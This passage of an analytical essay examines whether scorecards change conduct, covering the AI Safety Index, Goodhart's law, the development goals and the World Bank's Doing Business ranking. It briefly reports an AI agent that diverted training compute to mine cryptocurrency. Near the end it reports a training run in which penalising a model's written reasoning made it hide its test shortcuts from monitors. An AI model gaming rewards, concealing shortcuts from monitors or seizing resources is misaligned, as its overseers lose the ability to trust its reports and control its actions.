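Erkkilä argues that such rankings steer national policy toward a race for talent and data, and narrow the alternatives that governments consider. The study only partly supports the first claim. It details what the rankings and their accompanying reports recommend, but doesn't trace any government's decision to a ranking. Many national AI strategies discuss ethics at length, so governments were also getting ideas from elsewhere. The Global Index on Responsible AI shows that someone with the money and a different purpose can collect new data on rights.

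### What one institute counts as safety

Most of the indicators in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index came from the previous edition, but the Future of Life Institute's staff added two on current harms.

The indicator on military use covers how far a company supplies armed forces and what policies and safeguards it applies. The Future of Life Institute reasons that military failures can kill people and escalate conflicts, and that defense contracts may tempt companies to put speed before safety. Few would dispute that this matters, but people may disagree about what counts as a good result. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to allow any lawful use of its models because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Mistral's chief executive says that how defense ministries use its models is "not our business", and the company presents its military work as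 a way to make Europe less dependent on American suppliers. A pacifist might fail both companies for working with armed forces at all, while someone worried about a Russian attack might credit Mistral for helping European armies.

The other new indicator covers major incidents and how companies responded to them. Earlier editions relied heavily on benchmarks to assess current harms, but benchmarks can't show whether a company did anything after a chatbot encouraged someone's suicide. The incidents differ greatly in kind. Google's entry includes a lawsuit over a user's death, while Mistral's describes hackers stealing its source code. Alibaba's concerns an experimental AI agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training, which became known because Alibaba's researchers described it in a paper. Reviewers have to decide whether a company's grade should be lowered for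 being hacked or for an accident it reported itself.

The Institute lists harms that it still leaves out or barely covers, including damage to education, concentration of power and environmental costs. It gave one of its six domains to the control of very advanced AI, whereas an environmental organization with the same budget would probably have started with energy use. The Institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover this control, but says the need has become pressing. That is a defensible judgment about what matters most, but readers can't tell from the name "AI Safety Index" that the index depends on one.

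#### Credit for signing the Institute's statement

Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern whether a company has taken part in or endorsed a voluntary initiative. One is whether it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Institute organized that statement, but its description of the indicator doesn't mention this.

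The Future of Life Institute gives no separate reason for counting the survey, though an obvious one is that a company that answers is sharing information. For counting the statement, it argues that signing commits people publicly to restraint and puts global safety ahead of competition. Z.ai's chief executive has signed, as have a few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of those three companies' leaders have.

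Reviewers choose the weights, so the exact effect of these two indicators is unknown. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, getting an A instead of an F on one of them would add 4.0/(10 × 6), or about 0.07 points, to the overall score. On that assumption, xAI, which missed a passing grade by 0.05, could have passed by completing the questionnaire, and the signature of Z.ai's chief executive could easily account for the company's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud.

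The indicator on the statement is harder to justify. A company that opposed the ban on superintelligence would lose credit for information sharing even if it tested its models thoroughly and published everything it found. Someone who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone will see support for a ban as strong evidence of responsibility. Still, the indicator measures agreement with a policy, and the organization that scores the companies also campaigns for that policy.

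Outside reviewers reduce this problem but don't remove it. The Institute chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and they can give the statement no weight. But one of them, Stuart Russell, signed it. Another, David Krueger, initiated an earlier statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the grading sheets also list which company leaders signed that one. Experts on extreme risks naturally sign statements about them, so excluding every signatory would remove many of the people best qualified to review. A simpler solution would be for the Institute to publish each company's score with and without the indicators based on the Institute's own initiatives.

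### Experts, governments and the people affected

Experts are good at rejecting figures that nobody can collect or interpret. They can also work fast, like the UN's statisticians, who assembled more than 200 indicators in nine months. But they make political choices without always being able to say so, as with illicit flows, and they tend to prefer data they already know. Readers may also mistake an expert's choice for a scientific finding and not think to challenge it.

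Governments have more authority than statisticians to say what a society should aim for. They put inequality and corruption into the Sustainable Development Goals, and statisticians looking only for good data might well have left both out. But negotiators often reach agreement by choosing words that each side can read differently, which leaves someone else to settle the meaning later. Governments are also judged by the indicators, so some will try to remove one that could embarrass them.

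Civil society groups and affected people can identify things that officials and experts miss or would rather avoid, such as deaths in war, or the details of guide canes that blind people pointed out to Johnson and colleagues. But people need five to ten years to develop an influential indicator together, according to earlier research cited by Koerber, and few AI models stay in use for even half that long. Open consultations also favor organizations with staff. The 12,000 comments on the Sustainable Development Goals averaged about 30 per organization, more than most village associations could write.

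These groups can play different roles in choosing an indicator, such as one for the bank's duty to explain its refusals. People who have been refused loans could say what they needed to know and how they would have used it. Researchers could turn this into a test and check that it gives consistent results. Elected officials, or a regulator answerable to them, could set the pass mark, because a stricter one would cost banks money and might raise the price of loans. Banks could identify questions they can't answer without revealing another customer's data.

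The regulator would still have to decide whom to invite. If it asked the bank for names, it would get people who had applied but miss those who never did because they expected to be refused. Debt advisers and community groups could help find them, but the regulator would need to pay for their time, as companies pay the engineers they send to standards committees.

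## Whether scores change conduct

Suppose the regulator does all this and starts testing the bank's explanations. Two years later, the share of refused applicants who understand why they were refused has risen from 40 to 70 percent on the test. The bank may have become better at explaining its decisions, or its staff may have learned which questions the testers ask. Advocates of scoring mostly expect better explanations, but two well-known warnings from the 1970s give reasons to check whether staff have learned the questions instead.

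### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on controlling the money supply, while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. Economists had found a steady relationship between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money people held, so officials expected to control the growth of money by setting interest rates. After banking rules changed in 1971, banks competed harder for deposits, and the money supply grew much faster than this relationship predicted. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

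The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim at about the same time. He wrote that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school program in Texarkana, where officials paid a contractor according to pupils' test results. The contractor taught pupils the answers to questions on the test. As a result, the scores no longer showed what the pupils knew, and the teaching got worse.

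Both men described tendencies. Campbell spent much of his career urging governments to evaluate their programs, so he evidently thought measurement was useful. A score can rise for at least three reasons, only one of which its publisher wants. Suppose a ranking counts the days it takes to get a building permit for a standard warehouse in a country's largest city.

| Kind of change | What the government does | What builders notice |
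|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Drops a needless inspection everywhere | Shorter waits across the country |
| Improvement only in what is scored | Opens a fast lane for warehouses in the largest city | Shorter waits for a few of them |
| Manipulation of the score | Gets someone to record fewer days | Nothing |

To distinguish between these changes, someone has to collect figures that the ranking leaves out, for instance by asking builders in other cities how long they waited.

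### Child deaths and the Millennium Development Goals

The Millennium Development Goals are a large test of whether targets speed up progress, but the results are hard to interpret. The goals applied to all developing countries at once, so researchers mostly compare each country with its own past.

McArthur and Rasmussen (2018), in *Change of pace*, compared outcomes with what would have happened if earlier trends had continued. They estimated that faster progress saved 20.9 to 30.3 million lives, about two thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and that at least 74 million more children finished primary school. Results for undernourishment, water and sanitation were mixed, and the environmental indicators showed no systematic acceleration.

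The estimate of lives saved varies so much mainly because of child deaths. Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era* explains that one version extends each country's trend from 1990 to 2000, which implies that faster progress saved 18.7 million children. The other extends the trend from 1996 to 2001, which implies 9.7 million. The difference suggests that child deaths were already falling faster in the late 1990s, before the goals existed.

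Friedman, in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, looked for the year in which each indicator's trend changed. About half the indicators neither sped up nor slowed down between 1992 and 2008, and about a third, including child mortality, sped up before 2001. Debt payments was the only indicator that clearly sped up in 2001 or later in every version of the analysis. French (2016), in *Did the Millennium Development Goals Change Trends in Child Mortality?*, attributes the faster fall in child deaths since 2000 to a burst of economic growth that happened to coincide with the goals.

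Friedman suggests that many indicators had improved early because the UN chose aims that people were already campaigning for in the 1990s. He allows that the goals may have kept that progress going, or sped it up in some regions. Fewer children died, which is a real improvement, but the goals probably account for only part of it.

In 2022 a team of 61 researchers, drawing on more than 3,000 studies, reported that the Sustainable Development Goals had mainly changed how governments and organizations talk about development. Some governments had set up new units or committees, but the team found little evidence that they had redirected substantial amounts of money. Governments tended to pursue the goals that matched what they already wanted to do. Paraguay's national development plan for 2030, for example, dates from the year before the goals and was never merged with them.

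According to UNRIC's *SDGs*, a UN summary from July 2026, 36 percent of the Sustainable Development Goal targets were on track or progressing moderately, 49 percent were progressing too slowly and 15 percent had gone backwards. Eleven years of official monitoring have not been enough to get most targets on course, though these figures can't show whether the world would have done worse without the goals.

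### The ranking that governments competed to climb

The UN does not publish a ranking of countries for the SDGs. The World Bank did publish one for business regulation in Doing Business, an annual report that ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a small or medium-sized company. In 2005, Bank staff explained the appeal of a single rank: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". The 2020 edition covered 190 countries and based its ranking on ten sets of indicators.

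Many governments tried to improve their Doing Business rankings. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* counts 2,960 reforms in 184 economies since 2010. In 2012 President Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. Russia ranked 28th in the final edition. Social indicators had less influence on American policy in the 1970s.

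In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) report that more than 50 governments had committees that used the World Bank's Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. These countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere, and rose about 1.03 places in the ranking per reform, compared with 0.55. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the committees chose reforms strategically to improve the ranking. That is plausible, but they had no record of when each committee started, so some governments may have set one up when they were already climbing.

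Some of the reforms were real improvements. Kuwait let companies register online, and Morocco's committee went on to work on problems the ranking did not cover. Other reforms mostly improved the score. One country thoroughly simplified its building permits, but companies said they still had to meet an official at the end of the process who expected a bribe. Countries often got credit in the ranking for a law before anyone had carried it out.

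The Bank's evaluators also compared the ranking's figures with what companies said in surveys. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation was 0.23 for the time it took to get a building permit and 0.10 for an electricity connection. Some mismatch is unsurprising because the ranking described an imaginary standard company and the surveys covered real ones. Still, a government could hardly use the ranking's figures to find out whether its companies were waiting less.

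#### How the ranking ended

The manipulation that ended Doing Business took place inside the World Bank. The Bank suspended the report in August 2020 and later confirmed irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. A law firm that investigated for the Bank's board concluded in 2021 that staff had improved China's figures after pressure from senior leaders, while the Bank was seeking more capital from member governments. One of those leaders rejected the findings. With the original data, China would have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition instead of 78th. The investigators also found that staff had changed Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would replace Jordan as the most improved. The Bank ended the report in September 2021.

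The known irregularities affected four countries, and the corrections moved none of them by more than seven places, so most of the ranking may have been honest. But the Bank had a conflict of interest because it also advised governments on how to rise in its ranking. Some governments paid for this advice, and the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group noted that they could stop paying if their indicators did not improve. Campbell's warning about pressure therefore also applies to the people who produce the scores.

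The successor, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores each country separately on regulations, public services, and how well both work in practice. The Bank surveys thousands of real companies for the third part, which should make it harder for a government to get credit for a law nobody applies. Business Ready also counts some benefits to workers and the wider public, publishes its data so others can repeat the calculations, and gives no overall rank.

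Without a rank to compete for, governments may lose their reason to reform. The economist Steve Hanke predicted this when China led an earlier effort to drop the rankings, arguing that the report would become useless as a policy tool. Researchers will be able to test his prediction by comparing the number of reforms with and without rankings, and by asking companies which reforms helped.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

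The AI Safety Index has existed for two years and has already graded the same leading companies four times. The table shows the grades for five of these companies. For the first edition, it gives only letter grades, as reported in United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. The number of indicators in that edition comes from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
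|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

All five companies got a higher letter grade in the second edition than in the first. They may all have improved in seven months, but the Future of Life Institute had also cut the indicators from 42 to 33 and changed the panel. Only four reviewers, Russell, Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur, served on all four panels. If seven people grade every domain and one is replaced by someone who grades a full point higher, a company's overall score rises by 1/7, or about 0.14, even if its conduct stays the same. Most score changes since December 2025 are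 smaller than that.

Anthropic's overall score has hardly changed since July 2025, but its scores in individual domains have shifted more. The first two columns come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| Anthropic's grades | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | B | C+ |
| Current Harms | B- | C+ | B- |
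| Safety Frameworks | C | C+ | B- |
| Existential Safety | D | D | D+ |
| Governance and Accountability | A- | B- | B |
| Information Sharing | A- | A- | B+ |

Some of this may reflect changes to the Index. The July 2025 edition counted lobbying on safety laws under governance, and the next edition moved it to information sharing. Reviewers considered Anthropic relatively supportive of such laws, so the move may help explain why its governance grade fell from A- to B-.

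The rise in Safety Frameworks is odder, because the Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic dropped the promise that would have been hardest for it to keep, and now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. Reviewers criticized this change, but the framework had improved in other ways, and they credited its detailed definitions, a named officer responsible for carrying it out, and outside reviews.

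A grade gives a company little reason to keep such a promise. If reviewers had lowered Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade by a full point over the pause pledge, its overall score would have fallen by 1/6 of a point, from 2.66 to about 2.49. It would still have ranked first with a C+. If it paused, however, it could lose its lead over competitors that kept going.

Nobody can tell whether these companies would have kept their old pledges. A company that drops a promise it never meant to keep becomes more candid, but not necessarily more dangerous. However, outsiders can no longer hold it to that promise.

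### What companies did with the recommendations

Meta improved more than any other company between December 2025 and July 2026. Its grades rose in four of the six domains after it ran more safety evaluations, published a more detailed framework and answered the Institute's survey for the first time. It also rose from sixth place to fourth, but it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because the two companies that had ranked immediately above it did much worse in 2026.

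Meta did worse in one domain, Current Harms, where its grade fell from D+ to D-. One reviewer called Meta "notorious" over children's safety, citing a $375 million jury finding. Without the new indicator on incidents, the grade might not have reflected this.

Each edition of the Index tells companies what to improve, so one can check which recommendations they followed.

| What the Institute asked for | When | Situation in July 2026 |
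|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy | July 2025 | Published |
| Google DeepMind and Meta to do the same | July 2025 | Some details or related policies available |
| Meta to answer the survey | December 2025 | Answered |
| Anthropic to replace loosely defined risk thresholds with numerical ones | December 2025 | Institute still asking |
| Z.ai to publish the safety framework it had promised at a 2024 summit | July 2025 | No framework |
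| DeepSeek to publish a safety framework | July 2025 | No framework |
| All companies to publish a first concrete plan for controlling very advanced AI | July 2025 | No credible plan, according to the panel |

Companies did best on requests to publish or report something they already had. The scorecard clearly caused some companies to answer its survey, which would not otherwise have existed. Three of seven companies answered in July 2025, five of eight in December and five of nine in 2026, when xAI stopped answering. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He may know this from the companies, but he has an interest in its being true and gave no example of a decision that changed.

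Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the best candidate for a practice that changed because of the Index. The Future of Life Institute asked for it by name in July 2025, and by December the company had shared details and promised to publish it soon. But by then California had passed a law, SB 53, that protects whistleblowers at AI companies and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI had published its policy earlier, after journalists revealed how severely the company restricted criticism by former employees. The Institute connects recent safety framework updates with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

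There is better evidence that the Foundation Model Transparency Index had a direct effect, since companies published new facts in reports they wrote for it, although average scores later fell. In both cases, the scorecard mainly changed what companies disclosed. To learn whether it changes anything else, the Institute could publish a random half of its recommendations and keep the rest in a sealed list. If companies followed the published recommendations more often than the sealed ones over the next two years, that would be good evidence that the Index caused the difference. The drawback is that the Institute would have to withhold warnings about some things it thinks are dangerous.

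### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Google described a small technical parallel in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Developers train a model partly by rewarding good results and penalizing bad ones. They penalize shortcuts, in which a model gets a passing result without doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, which people or monitoring software can read to spot shortcuts.

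In one training run, Google accidentally applied the penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The first figure alone would have made the training look successful. Google cites this run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

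The training run shows that a penalty can lead to concealment without anyone intending to deceive. Training reinforces whatever lowers the penalty, and leaving a shortcut out of the text lowers it just as not taking the shortcut does. Companies, by contrast, have managers who can foresee criticism and decide what to disclose. Those managers have a reason to say less next time if reviewers mark their company down for an admission about its testing but give a silent competitor the benefit of the doubt. There is no evidence yet that any company has responded to the AI Safety Index in this way.

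### How the predictions fared

The AI companies with the lowest scores have changed least, although people who think principles need indicators expected comparison to put pressure on the worst performers. DeepSeek has ignored the same request for a year, and Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their models' weights. The Doing Business ranking had much more influence, probably because investors paid attention to it. In an experiment by Doshi and colleagues, seeing the ranking affected which countries professional investors thought offered good opportunities. Nobody has shown that customers leave an AI company because it got a D in safety, and New York's employers face no penalty for a low hiring ratio.

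The prediction that better measurement can repair the losses has been tested less. Meta's lower grade for Current Harms modestly supports it, if the new indicators were the reason for the grade. Business Ready will provide a better test, because the institution that produced Doing Business is now measuring much the same subject with methods designed to fix known faults. If governments raise their scores by making changes that companies notice, the people who blamed poor measurement for the problems with Doing Business will have been largely right.

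Critics who think measuring a principle changes it were right about much of what happened to Doing Business. Presidents made a rank a national goal, and governments chose reforms that would move them up the ranking. The critics were less accurate about the SDGs. Most governments adopted the vocabulary but carried on with their existing plans, whereas the critics had expected indicators to change what people do as well as how they talk. An indicator that isn't backed by money, law or public embarrassment may be too weak to distort anything.
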